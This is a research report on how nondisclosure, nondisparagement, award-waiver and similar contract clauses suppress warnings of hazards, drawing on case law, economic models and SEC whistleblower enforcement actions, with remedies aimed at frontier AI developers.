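# Nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements and the disclosure of hazards: evidence from finance, medicine and technology, and remedies for frontier AI developers

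## What silence clauses are and what the law already lets people say

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, or a term in a longer contract, that forbids someone from revealing specified information. A nondisparagement clause forbids critical statements about a company, including true ones based on public facts. Companies put these and several related terms into contracts with employees, contractors, customers, patients and outside researchers. This report calls them all "silence clauses". *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that between 33% and 57% of US workers are bound by an NDA or a similar term.

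These clauses mostly cover ordinary business information, such as customer lists and source code. They become a safety matter when someone who signed one learns of a danger to people outside the contract, such as investors, patients, co-workers or the public. Finance and medicine had to deal with clauses that silenced such warnings long before AI developers did. In 2024, news broke that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms and losing equity they had already earned. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, credits that episode with first drawing lawmakers to the subject. Existing law is poorly suited to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because the exceptions to silence clauses mostly protect reports of lawbreaking,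 and many of the harms people fear from advanced AI would break no law.

### One clause and four listeners

Take an engineer at a company that makes infusion pumps, the machines that feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. On the first day of work the engineer signs this invented clause:

> During and after employment, the Employee shall not disclose any non-public information about the Company to anyone, or make any statement likely to harm the Company's reputation.

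Two years later the engineer sees test results in which the pump delivers twice the set dose. Sending them to the medical device regulator breaks the clause as written, because a regulator is a person and the results are not public. Giving them to a journalist breaks it in two ways, by disclosing nonpublic information and by hurting the company's reputation. If the company later publishes a recall notice, the facts are no longer secret, but the engineer still cannot tell the journalist that managers knew for months, because that would hurt the company's reputation. Read literally, the clause also forbids warning a colleague on another team. If the engineer then takes a job with a rival pump maker, the engineer must keep quiet about the fault even if the rival buys the same faulty part.

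Real clauses can be just as broad. The Weinstein Company's clause, as Arnow-Richman and colleagues report, covered non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the firm and its executives. TaskRabbit's barred disparagement of the company, its investors and its agents. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency for private-sector labour law, reproduced another clause in *Prime Communications, LP and Spencer D. Smith* (2026). Prime, a telecommunications retailer in Texas, paid Smith, a departing analyst, $5,000 in 2019 for a promise to make no negative remarks about it, "whether true or untrue", and to contact none of its employees. Smith objected on the phone that this seemed to rule out talking to friends. The human resources representative replied that he could contact people but they could not discuss Prime, and Smith signed the same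 day.

The law distinguishes roughly four audiences for a disclosure: the company itself, a government agency, other workers, and the public, which includes journalists, customers and rival employers. Most exceptions to silence clauses cover only disclosures to an agency. California's general whistleblower statute also protects employees who report a legal violation inside the company, according to LawAI, and labour law protects some talk among workers. Speech to the public is the least protected, although several states passed laws after #MeToo that free people to talk about harassment and certain other misconduct at work. The limited protection for public speech matters most where no agency is responsible for acting on a hazard, because there is then nowhere useful to send a confidential report.

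### The kinds of clause and when people sign them

Employees usually sign their first NDA when they are hired, as one of several mandatory forms, and an employer can also put confidentiality rules in a staff handbook. Outsiders sign NDAs to get access, as when a hospital licenses software or a researcher wants to examine an unreleased product or a company's data. No statute fixes what an NDA may cover. As Hrdy and Seaman point out in the *Yale Law Journal*, the parties decide its scope, so it can cover much more than trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because a company keeps it secret and that the law protects even without a contract.

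Nondisparagement clauses often appear in severance agreements, which pay departing employees to sign. Confidentiality clauses in settlements keep the claim, the facts or the payment secret. Hoffman and Lampmann, in *Hushing Contracts*, give two well-known examples. Zelda Perkins, a former assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein, accepted £250,000 not to reveal that he had harassed her, and broke the agreement nineteen years later, in 2017. The gymnast McKayla Maroney's settlement with USA Gymnastics, over abuse by the doctor Larry Nassar, required her to pay $125,000 if she spoke about it, a demand the organisation dropped after a public outcry. Employers can also require secrecy in private arbitration. In March 2026 the NLRB upheld such a term, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pfizer Arbitration Gag Provision Is Lawful, Labor Board Rules* (2026).

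Perkins and Maroney knew what they were promising not to say because they signed settlements, which are post-dispute agreements. The company generally has to pay for silence in a settlement. An NDA signed at hiring is a pre-dispute agreement. No problem has arisen yet, so nobody can put a value on what the employee may later want to reveal, and the company gives little beyond the job itself in return for the promise.

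A less obvious kind of clause, the award waiver, leaves a person free to report to an agency but makes them give up any whistleblower reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays some people whose information leads to penalties, so a waiver removes much of the incentive to risk reporting. *De Facto Gag Clauses* (2014) argued that courts should refuse to enforce terms that materially weaken such incentives, when no court had yet ruled on the question.

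A duty to notify requires someone to tell the employer when an investigator contacts them, or before they hand anything over. Two of Prime's other severance agreements contained such a duty, alongside a promise not to "voluntarily assist any agency or 3rd party" against the company. In 2021, California's civil rights agency alleged that the games company Activision Blizzard had pressured employees into accepting a similar duty, according to Arnow-Richman and colleagues. A duty to notify does not by itself forbid any report, but it gives the company the name of the person talking and time to prepare.

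### What companies have good reason to keep secret

Confidentiality still has legitimate uses. A company that spends heavily on research needs some assurance that employees will not take the results to a competitor, and even critics of broad NDAs accept this. *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (Upjohn Institute, 2026), which summarises research on the harm broad NDAs do, counts protecting trade secrets as a proper use of narrow ones. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a rival could obtain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or algorithmic secrets simply by hiring someone who had access to them. Confidentiality can also serve safety, because a public account of a dangerous capability might help somebody reproduce it.

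In settlements, secrecy can also serve the victim. Hoffman and Lampmann quote Debra Katz, a plaintiffs' lawyer, who says that people who want privacy will not come forward if they cannot end the matter privately. They also report the argument that many disputes would not settle without secrecy. Both reasons matter, but they better justify hiding a name or a sum than hiding the underlying danger. The trade-secret argument does little to justify nondisparagement clauses, which cover criticism even when it contains no secret.

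### Lawful, enforceable, or merely frightening

People who argue about silence clauses often confuse three questions: whether the clause is lawful to write, meaning that no agency can act against the company for offering it; whether a court would enforce it; and whether it keeps people quiet. The answers can differ for the same clause. Contract law mostly deals with enforcement. A company usually faces no penalty for writing an unenforceable term, and the person who signs it has only the wording to go by.

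Under the principle of freedom of contract, US courts generally let competent adults sign away what they like. The main general limit is the public-policy doctrine, under which courts refuse to enforce a term that does too much harm to a public interest. The California Court of Appeal's *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000) illustrates the doctrine. Loralynn Halferty had put about $90,000 into ventures run by Marion Hixon, the insurance agent who recommended them. When Halferty grew suspicious, Hixon agreed in January 1994 to repay the money with interest, on condition that Halferty not tell anyone, including regulators, about the agreement or the events behind it. Halferty complained to Hixon's employer anyway. The employer dismissed Hixon, the securities industry's self-regulatory body opened an investigation, and in June 1994 Hixon sued Halferty for breach of contract.

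Halferty won. The court applied the test in section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under that test, a term is unenforceable if legislation says so, or if the interest in enforcing it is "clearly outweighed in the circumstances by a public policy against the enforcement". The court found such a policy in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and in the self-regulator's rules, both of which exist to protect investors. But even though the clause was void, Halferty was a defendant for nearly five years between Hixon's filing suit and the judgment in April 1999, and an appeal followed.

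Courts usually look for the public policy in statutes and regulations, though *Cariveau* accepts judge-made law as a source too. An employee who wants to warn of a hazard that no existing rule covers therefore has a weaker case against the contract. Results also depend on facts the signer may not know. *Don't Fear NDAs*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists a 2009 appeal ruling that refused to enforce an employee's release of claims under the False Claims Act, the federal law on fraud against the government. It also lists a 2010 ruling that upheld such a release because the government already knew of the fraud.

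Hoffman and Lampmann would strengthen the doctrine. They argue that courts should give more weight to the harm an agreement does to outsiders and less to whether the parties truly consented, and that under this test courts should generally refuse to enforce contracts that hide sexual misconduct. They see the case-by-case method as a safeguard, since courts can reverse course if they misjudge the consequences. But the method also makes it harder for people to decide whether to speak. LawAI observes that even with a lawyer's help, a whistleblower often cannot predict whether judge-made protections will apply.

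### The trade secret immunity

Congress made one exception much more definite in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. *Exceptions to prohibitions* (18 U.S.C. 1833) now shields people from criminal and civil liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law" when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects disclosures in sealed court filings. If the pump engineer suspected a violation, the engineer could therefore give the test results to a lawyer to pass to the regulator, even if the results were a trade secret.

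The immunity from trade secret liability does not apply if an engineer thinks a pump is dangerous but lawful. It never covers disclosures to a journalist or a colleague. It also does not protect against claims for breach of contract, so an employee facing one may have to rely on the public-policy doctrine.

Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy document on reporting, in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information. *Title 18* of the U.S. Code counts contractors and consultants as employees for this purpose. The only penalty for omitting the notice is that the employer cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney fees if it later sues that person over a trade secret, so an employer that never sues faces no penalty.

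Other federal rules protect reports to agencies more directly. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding communication with SEC staff about a possible violation. The rule expressly mentions confidentiality agreements, in a passage that the Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* quotes. The National Whistleblower Center notes that since 2017 procurement rules have barred federal money for contracts with firms whose internal confidentiality agreements restrict lawful reports of waste, fraud or abuse to the proper authority.

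### Labour law and *McLaren Macomb*

Labour law is unusual in that it limits what silence clauses employers can write and protects speech to other workers. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together over their working conditions, with or without a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a hospital had offered furloughed staff severance agreements that forbade them to disparage the hospital or disclose the terms. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) held that the offer broke the law whether or not anyone signed. The NLRB's *Board Rules that Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements* explains that such an offer is itself an attempt to deter people from using their rights, at a moment when they may feel they must give up those rights to get the money.

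The Board's test, as the judge in *Prime Communications* explained, is whether an employer's conduct reasonably tended to restrain employees, regardless of the employer's motive and whether anyone was actually silenced. These rulings are therefore poor evidence of how much clauses deter. But their remedy is stronger than a court's refusal to enforce a clause. Prime had to rescind the overbroad language and tell the former employees who had signed it, in writing, that it would not be given effect. That order came in April 2026, more than six years after Smith signed.

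The decision's reach is limited. Thompson Coburn (2026) lists safety among the working conditions that employees may discuss, but the Act covers only non-supervisory staff, so managers are not protected. The Act also less clearly protects warnings about danger to customers that have no link to working conditions.

*McLaren Macomb* may also be overruled. The NLRB's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on it in February 2025, but the decision remained law, and Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) describes an administrative judge applying it as late as May 2026. When the Board itself applied it in *Prime Communications*, two of the three members noted that they were open to reconsidering it but lacked the three-member majority needed to overrule it. The Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up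 Policy Shift*. Later that month, general counsel Carey confirmed in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) that she had asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a pending case, *Valley Radiology*. In September the new majority reversed a precedent for the first time, one on worker outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

The Board appears not to have ruled in *Valley Radiology* by early December 2026, and Jackson Lewis advises that existing precedent controls until the Board changes it. A reversal still looks likely. If the Board returned to its 2020 standard, described in the Sixth Circuit's *McLaren Macomb v. NLRB*, an employer could lawfully offer these terms unless the circumstances of the offer tended to interfere with employees' rights.

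## The economics of agreeing to stay silent

Economists usually presume that a contract between two willing adults leaves both better off, since otherwise one of them would have refused to sign. A silence clause can benefit both signers and still do great damage, because the people who would use the information take no part in the bargain. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. If the pump engineer from the earlier example is paid to keep quiet about the dosing fault, the engineer and the company both gain, since the company avoids a recall, but patients bear the harm.

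The harm from a silence clause differs from many other externalities because the clause hides the fact that would make outsiders object. People who live beside a noisy factory, by contrast, can hear it, so they can sue or lobby. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, give three reasons why employer and employee are unlikely to take full account of what others lose. First, they often sign at hiring, before there is anything to reveal. Second, outsiders, such as future job seekers, take no part in the negotiation. Third, outsiders cannot value information they do not know exists. An employee who signs on departure instead knows what the agreement will conceal, but the other two problems remain.

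### Why good employers cannot stand out

In the 2026 PNAS version of their paper, Sockin and colleagues build a framework on the idea that an NDA makes it legally risky to share bad news about an employer, but not good news. Workers therefore hold back some of the bad news, and the employer's public reputation ends up better than its conduct deserves.

The larger effect is on comparisons between employers. Suppose that 10% of workers at a good employer and 40% at a bad one have a bad experience, and that everyone posts a review. If NDAs then silence three quarters of the unhappy workers at both, bad reviews fall to about 3% at the good employer and 14% at the bad one, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to less than 12. Both employers look better than they are, but the good one has lost most of its advantage in hiring. It also gains little by dropping its own NDAs,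 unless job seekers know that its rival still uses them, because they would see 10% bad reviews there against 14% at the rival.

The theory of reputation behind this comes from a model in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2018). *Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2021) describes the model as having more than one equilibrium, meaning a state that nobody can gain by leaving on their own. Bad employers survive by passing for good ones where workers have little information, and fewer do where workers have more. *What's the Inside Scoop?* (Sockin and Sojourner, 2023) calls the underlying problem a catch-22, because the negative information that job seekers value most is also the riskiest to supply.

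*Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* states the two premises the framework needs: NDAs suppress negative disclosures, and job seekers rely on such disclosures. Both could fail, because employees still talk privately and good employers may find other ways to signal quality. These other sources of information seem much weaker for hazards than for working conditions. Unlike a job seeker, who may well have a friend inside the company, a patient attached to an infusion pump almost certainly has no friend at the manufacturer.

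### Hush money and the next victim

In 1988 Xerox settled with two families who lived near its plant in Webster, New York, where a hazardous chemical had leaked into the groundwater. The families blamed the plant's discharges for illnesses, including a rare cancer in a teenage girl. Xerox paid about $4.75 million and relocated them without admitting liability, and the judge sealed the records and barred everyone involved from discussing the case with the press or the public. *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) uses the case to introduce a model of who gains and loses from such a deal.

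In their model, a defendant may have harmed two people. The early plaintiff knows the defendant is to blame. The later plaintiff, if there is one, blames bad luck until publicity about the early case points to the defendant. The defendant knows how strong the early case is and whether a later plaintiff exists, while the early plaintiff knows only the odds. The early plaintiff names a price for an open settlement and another for a sealed one, and the defendant accepts one or goes to trial. A trial always alerts the later plaintiff, an open settlement does so less often, and a sealed settlement does so least often.

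If a later suit would cost the defendant V, and the chance of alerting the later plaintiff is g(open) after an open settlement and g(sealed) after a sealed one, then sealing saves the defendant V × (g(open) − g(sealed)) on average. The early plaintiff can charge for that saving.

Some invented figures that fit the model's assumptions show where the money comes from:

- A court would award $800,000 on average against a highly culpable defendant and $200,000 against a less culpable one.
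- A trial costs each side $100,000, and a later suit would cost the defendant $1 million.
- An open settlement alerts the later plaintiff half the time, and a sealed one a tenth of the time.
- The early plaintiff puts even odds on high culpability and, separately, on the existence of a later plaintiff.

The early plaintiff then does best by asking $900,000 for an open settlement and $1.2 million for a sealed one. Any defendant who expects another plaintiff pays the higher amount for a sealed settlement. Among defendants who expect no other plaintiff, the highly culpable settle openly and the less culpable go to trial. If the law banned sealed settlements, the early plaintiff's best single demand would be $800,000, and the plaintiff's expected return, net of trial costs, would fall from $850,000 to $625,000. A later plaintiff's chance of finding out would rise from 10% to 50%.

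So the option of secrecy is worth $225,000 to the early plaintiff. Of that, $200,000 matches what the defendant expects to save because the later plaintiff is less likely to sue. The other $25,000 comes from highly culpable defendants who face no later plaintiff. They pay more because offering two prices helps the early plaintiff tell defendants apart. With other numbers, sealing can also make settlement more likely, saving trial costs that the parties can share.

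In the cases they analyse, Daughety and Reinganum find that early plaintiffs always prefer to have the sealed option and later plaintiffs never do. Less obviously, the average plaintiff sometimes gains from it, as in the figures above, and the defendant sometimes loses. They conclude that sealing should be neither always banned nor always allowed, and would leave the decision to judges. A sequel, *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002), considers later plaintiffs who can also learn from the early case how culpable the defendant is.

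The 1999 paper supports secrecy less strongly than that conclusion suggests, at least where a hazard persists. The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out continuing risks of harm. In the model, both injuries have already happened, so secrecy only changes who gets compensated. If the well is still contaminated, secrecy also leads to new victims, and paying the first family more does not prevent that.

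### Secrecy and the safety of the product

Daughety and Reinganum examined product safety in *Secrecy and Safety* (2005). A single firm sells a product over two periods, and at first neither the firm nor its customers know how likely the product is to cause harm. By the end of the first period, the firm has learned this from injured customers' complaints. It then chooses whether to keep the product or pay for a new one of unknown safety. Customers learn what the firm knows under openness, but under confidentiality each injured customer settles in secret, so new customers have to guess how safe the product is.

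Secrecy reduces safety in two ways. It keeps injured customers from pooling evidence, so fewer of them can prove that the product caused their injury. In the model, the firm keeps its product if the probability of no harm is at least

μ − t / (N × L)

where μ is the average safety of a new product, t the cost of replacing the old one, N the number of customers, and L the combined loss to firm and customer from one injury, including the cost of settling claims. Fewer provable claims mean lower settlement costs, hence a smaller L and a lower bar. Suppose an injury does $10,000 of damage, settling a provable claim costs the two sides $5,000 between them, replacement costs $500 per customer, and new products are safe for 90% of users on average. If 80% of injured customers can prove their case under openness, L is $14,000, and the firm replaces any product that harms more than 13.6% of users.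 If secrecy cuts that share to 20%, L is $11,000 and the firm tolerates harm to 14.5%.

That is a small difference, but secrecy also changes what people buy. A firm with a safe product wants to charge more for it, and a firm with a dangerous product wants to copy the high price. Wary customers buy less often at high prices, so the safest products lose the most sales, much as good employers lose their advantage in hiring. Daughety and Reinganum show that confidentiality lowers the average safety of products sold, even when it doesn't affect whether injured customers can prove their claims.

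Lower safety can be efficient in this model. When only customers can get hurt, the price reflects the risk they expect to bear, and the firm replaces its product when it should. When bystanders are also at risk, such as pedestrians who could be hit by a car with a faulty part, their uncompensated losses affect neither the price nor the firm's legal bills. The firm therefore keeps products it should replace, under openness as well as secrecy.

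Some firms in the model would pay an auditor to prove that they keep no secrets, because customers would then stop being wary. They would pay less as secrecy became more effective at defeating claims, and Daughety and Reinganum observe that few real firms, if any, commit to openness. They also warn that a ban on sealing court records would achieve little if courts still enforced private contracts of silence, because parties would use those contracts to keep the same secrets, with even less visible to judges.

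In the model, the firm learns about the danger only from customers who have already been hurt. This assumption limits how widely the result applies, because it excludes the situation people worry about most at frontier AI developers, in which an engineer reads a bad test result before anyone gets hurt.

### What it costs to keep one engineer quiet

Suppose the pump engineer is leaving the company and believes that breaking a silence clause carries a 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost them $400,000. The expected cost of speaking is $20,000. Speaking would avert an expected $2.5 million of harm to strangers but earn the engineer nothing. An engineer who considered only their own finances would stay quiet, and would have signed the clause for almost any payment.

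Most people are not that indifferent, so suppose the engineer would give up $15,000 to get the warning out. Suppose also that the warning would cost the company $1 million in recalls. Any severance payment above $15,000 makes signing worthwhile for the engineer, and the company would pay far more than that. If they agree on $25,000, the engineer will keep the promise after signing, because the $20,000 expected cost of a suit exceeds the $15,000 the engineer would give up to warn people. Both parties are better off, but strangers lose a hundred times what the company paid. The strangers would outbid the company if they knew the engineer had a warning to give.

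Employers can buy silence for even less at hiring. A new engineer who feels just as strongly about hiding such a danger, but sees a 1% chance of ever learning of one, would promise silence for only $150.

The table shows how the engineer's choice after signing changes with the law and the contract. It assumes that $100,000 of the $400,000 is legal fees, which the engineer would pay even after winning.

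| Situation | Expected money from speaking | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Clause that a court would enforce | −$20,000 | Stays silent |
| Void clause, and the engineer knows it | −$5,000 | Speaks |
| Void clause, but the engineer believes the wording | −$20,000 | Stays silent |
| Enforceable clause, with a 10% chance of a $500,000 reward | +$30,000 | Speaks |
| The same reward, but the engineer has signed an award waiver and abides by it | −$20,000 | Stays silent |
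| Enforceable clause, with a 50% chance of losing $1 million of equity | −$520,000 | Stays silent |

Voiding the clause works only if the engineer knows it is void and can bear the remaining cost of a lawsuit, as Loralynn Halferty had to.

A reward, by contrast, gives the engineer a reason to report even under a clause that a court would enforce. The engineer could take the severance money and report anyway, so a company would also want the engineer to waive any award. But rewards like the SEC's depend on a penalty for breaking the law, so reporting a danger that breaks no law would earn the engineer nothing.

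Equity can make the deterrent much larger. Cancelling shares may be much easier for a company than winning a lawsuit, so the table uses a 50% chance instead of 5%. The engineer would then have to sue to get the shares back. Speaking would be worthwhile only if the expected reward exceeded $505,000. If the engineer had already earned the shares, as in the OpenAI episode, the company could obtain a signature by threatening to take them away, without offering any new money. Voiding the clause would help only if the law also protected the shares.

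### The case for confidentiality

The best argument for secret settlements is that they pay victims more. Defendants value silence and plaintiffs accept money for it, according to the free-market defence summarised in *Illuminating Secrecy*. *Hush money* supports this argument with a model in which a ban makes early plaintiffs worse off, and sometimes plaintiffs on average too. The counterargument is that later victims unknowingly provide much of the extra money, and that the model leaves out new injuries. Payments also might not fall in practice. Interviewees told the Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) that settlement amounts did not drop after one such reform.

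Privacy is harder to weigh because Daughety and Reinganum assign it no value in their model. Later victims in the model benefit from learning that the defendant may be to blame, so a settlement that hides only the victim's name can preserve most of that benefit. Hiding the name protects the victim less in a small workplace, where colleagues can identify them from the facts alone.

Sockin and colleagues present the trade-secret defence as a rival to their own account. If NDAs protect secrets and firms share the resulting profits with their staff, employers that use NDAs may have better reviews because they are better places to work. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026) partly answers this defence by arguing that other law already protects most of the valuable information, so courts could enforce confidentiality agreements more narrowly without exposing it. This argument is less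 reassuring when the evidence of a defect is itself a trade secret, as a detailed test report might be.

Confidentiality may also make people more candid inside a firm. Engineers might write blunter incident reports if they expect no journalist to read them, and a company that fears leaks may prefer that nobody write anything down. None of these models includes such behaviour. But Sockin and colleagues suggest that NDAs may also keep managers from finding out what they need to change. Which effect is larger probably varies from firm to firm. A rule that protected reports to a regulator but not to the press would discourage internal candour less than one that protected both.

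The models are least useful for information that is dangerous in itself. In *Hush money*, publicity can only lead to another lawsuit. Suppose that publishing the pump's test results would also create a 1% chance of an attack on hospital pumps that would do $300 million of harm. The expected harm from publication is $3 million, more than the $2.5 million it would avert, so the engineer should not publish. Telling the regulator in confidence could still avert most of the original harm at much less risk. The danger of helping attackers is therefore a much better reason to restrict who hears the details than to forbid telling anyone. This argument assumes that some agency can receive the warning and act on it.

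We cannot determine from theory how many people a clause silences, how much of what they know gets out anyway, or how companies would respond if the law freed people to talk. Even the direction of some effects is unclear. *Building Human Capital* gives reasons why narrower NDAs might hurt an employer's recruitment, by drawing attention to its problems, or help it, by reducing applicants' uncertainty. Reform can also hurt people it was meant to help. Chen, Ma and Zhang, in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, find that startups hired about 8% fewer women after states weakened NDAs in harassment cases. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, whether sealing helps or hurts plaintiffs on average depends partly on how likely it is that another victim exists, which the defendant usually knows better than anyone.

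## The SEC's enforcement record on clauses that impede whistleblowers

Since 2015 the SEC has brought more than two dozen cases over contracts and conduct that impeded people from communicating with its staff. Silence clauses rarely become public, but the SEC's orders often reproduce their wording, and many give the number of people who signed. The cases are therefore good evidence of what companies put in contracts and how they rewrote the terms after the SEC objected, but much weaker evidence of how many people kept quiet.

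### Rewards for reporting and a rule to protect them

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, after the financial crisis. People can earn an award if they voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with a penalty above $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, as Legal Dive explains. Congress also banned retaliation and provided for confidentiality. But a Senate committee called the minimum payout a critical part of the programme, because people would weigh it against "the enormous risk of blowing the whistle". The SEC quotes that passage when it penalises companies for interfering with awards.

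Rule 21F-17(a), which took effect in August 2011, forbids "any action to impede" an individual from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as such an action. JD Supra's *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority* reproduces the rule's exception for agreements covering certain information about a lawyer's representation of a client.

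The rule applies to every "person", so it covers private companies as well as listed ones, and brokers' dealings with customers as well as employers' dealings with staff. The SEC also treats a clause as a violation even if the company never enforced it.

The rule is much narrower about who may receive the warning and what the warning may concern. Suppose the maker of the infusion pump sells shares to the public and tells investors that its pumps are safe, although its own tests show the double dose. The engineer could report that to the SEC as possible fraud, and the company could not lawfully use a contract to impede the report. The rule would not protect a letter about the same tests to the medical device regulator or to a hospital. If the company had not misled investors or broken any other securities law, the rule would not help the engineer.

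### Permission, notice and declarations

The first case concerned KBR, a Houston engineering firm. KBR made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. Some of those investigations involved possible securities violations, so an employee who wanted to go to the SEC first needed permission from KBR's own lawyers. According to the SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), KBR paid $130,000 and amended the statement to say that employees could report to federal agencies without its approval.

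Other companies set financial penalties for speaking without permission. Brink's, which paid $400,000 in 2022, barred employees from giving confidential information to any third party without an executive's written authorisation. Employees who broke the rule risked paying $75,000 plus the company's legal fees, according to NYU Law's record of the case. The SEC objected that employees had to choose between that risk and identifying themselves to Brink's as whistleblowers.

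Activision Blizzard's separation agreements permitted truthful statements to an agency only if the former employee told the company of a request within one business day and let it take whatever steps it thought appropriate to limit the disclosure (clause reproduced in Calitri, *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement*). The agreements also had a carve-out stating that the release did not bar anyone from communicating with the SEC, but the SEC found a violation anyway (Willkie, 2023). A general carve-out evidently does not make up for a specific obstacle elsewhere in the contract. Activision paid $35 million, but nobody outside the SEC can tell how much of that was for the clause, because the penalty also covered a second charge, about how the company decided what to tell investors about its workforce (SEC, *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing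 to Maintain Disclosure Controls*, 2023).

From 2011 to 2022, CBRE, a property services firm, made separation pay conditional on departing employees declaring that they had filed no complaint against it with any federal agency. The declaration did not forbid future reports, but an employee who had already gone to the SEC in confidence had to either sign a false statement or give up the money and let the company guess why. According to the SEC (2023), CBRE paid $375,000 and wrote to more than 800 people who had signed, explaining that they could contact SEC staff.

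The hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw used both a broad NDA and a similar declaration. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), its employment agreements defined confidential information to include anything learned on the job that could reasonably be expected to harm the firm if outsiders knew it. That definition would cover evidence of fraud. To receive deferred compensation (pay held back until later) and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees also had to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government body. Some agreements required employees who did not sign, or who withdrew their signature, to return deferred pay they had already received and cover the firm's costs of recovering it.

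The SEC noted that the employees who had to sign generally had greater access to confidential information. D. E. Shaw paid $10 million. Of the SEC's cases, this one most resembles OpenAI's use of equity to obtain signatures, because in both the company controlled a sum far larger than an ordinary severance payment.

### Customers who could answer but not ask

From 2020 to July 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities typically asked clients to sign a confidential release when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. At least 362 clients signed, for amounts from about $1,000 to $165,000. The SEC (2024) found in its order that the release required clients to keep secret all information relating to the account, including the facts of the dispute.

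J.P. Morgan's release agreement let clients respond to "any inquiry" from the SEC, but the SEC can only inquire if it already suspects something, and the client might be the only outsider who knows. The firm sometimes reported disputes to the securities industry's self-regulatory body, as that body's rules required, while forbidding the clients to report them. The SEC held that the firm's own reports did not excuse the clause. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) attributes the $18 million penalty solely to the violation of the whistleblower rule.

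The order also gives rare evidence of what a firm will pay for silence. J.P. Morgan sometimes offered clients more than the amount it had calculated for the dispute, and at least once the extra payment was larger than that amount. This is consistent with the model in *Hush money*, in which defendants pay more for a sealed settlement. The evidence is only suggestive because the release also ended the client's right to sue, which is worth something by itself.

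In another case, settled in September 2024, some clients had to state that they had never reported the dispute to a securities regulator and promise that they never would. According to the National Law Review, the firms involved paid $240,000 in total.

### Award waivers

Recently, the SEC has most often acted against clauses that waive the right to a whistleblower award. If a report leads to a $20 million sanction and the SEC collects all of it, the award is between $2 million and $6 million. Someone who signs a waiver and abides by it gets nothing, although they keep the same right to report.

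Waiving the award can strongly affect the decision to report even when success is unlikely. An employee who sees a 5% chance of such a sanction has an expected award of $100,000 to $300,000 to weigh against the risk of a ruined career. People who would have reported without an award still will, so the waiver mainly deters those who needed the money to justify the risk.

Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, paid $225,000 over its waivers in 2023. Schweller (2023), in *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule*, reports that 22 former employees signed them and describes the case as the first of its kind against a privately held company. An official said in the SEC's announcement (SEC, 2023) that both private and public companies must avoid agreements that "in any way disincentivize" reports. This matters for privately held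 AI developers, as OpenAI was when whistleblowers complained to the SEC about its agreements in 2024.

On 9 September 2024 the SEC settled with seven companies, mostly over waivers. ABC News' *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules* lists the penalties, which ranged from $19,500 for Smart for Life to $1,386,000 for Acadia Healthcare and totaled just over $3 million.

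Acadia runs behavioural health facilities across the United States. The SEC's *In the Matter of Acadia Healthcare Company, Inc* (2024) covers 98 agreements that waived the right to a whistleblower award and 56 more with a harsher term. In one of the 56, the employee promised not to file a complaint about past events with any local, state or federal agency, and to ask any agency that took up such a complaint to drop it. Read literally, that would bar a nurse from telling a health inspector about danger to patients. The SEC could act because the term also covered complaints to the SEC.

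TransUnion, the credit reporting company, had 29 agreements that waived whistleblower awards. The SEC's *In the Matter of TransUnion* (2024) also describes three contracts that barred individual contractors from voluntarily giving agencies confidential information about the business. If the law compelled them to disclose it, they had to give TransUnion at least ten days' written notice first.

The most recent case concerns Foot Locker, the shoe retailer. From at least July 2020 to June 2024, about 148 departing employees signed separation agreements that let them take part in government investigations but required them to waive "any award of monetary or other benefits". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the signers included senior executives and finance and legal staff, who would be well placed to notice accounting fraud. Foot Locker paid $148,000.

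### How the companies changed their contracts

After the SEC contacted J.P. Morgan, the firm replaced a clause that only let clients answer questions. The new clause stated that nothing prohibited clients from disclosing information to any government or regulatory authority. The firm also wrote to clients who had signed the old version. Acadia, TransUnion and Monolith told signers that their agreements did not limit their ability to obtain a whistleblower award. Without such notice, a former employee might never learn that the old wording no longer applied.

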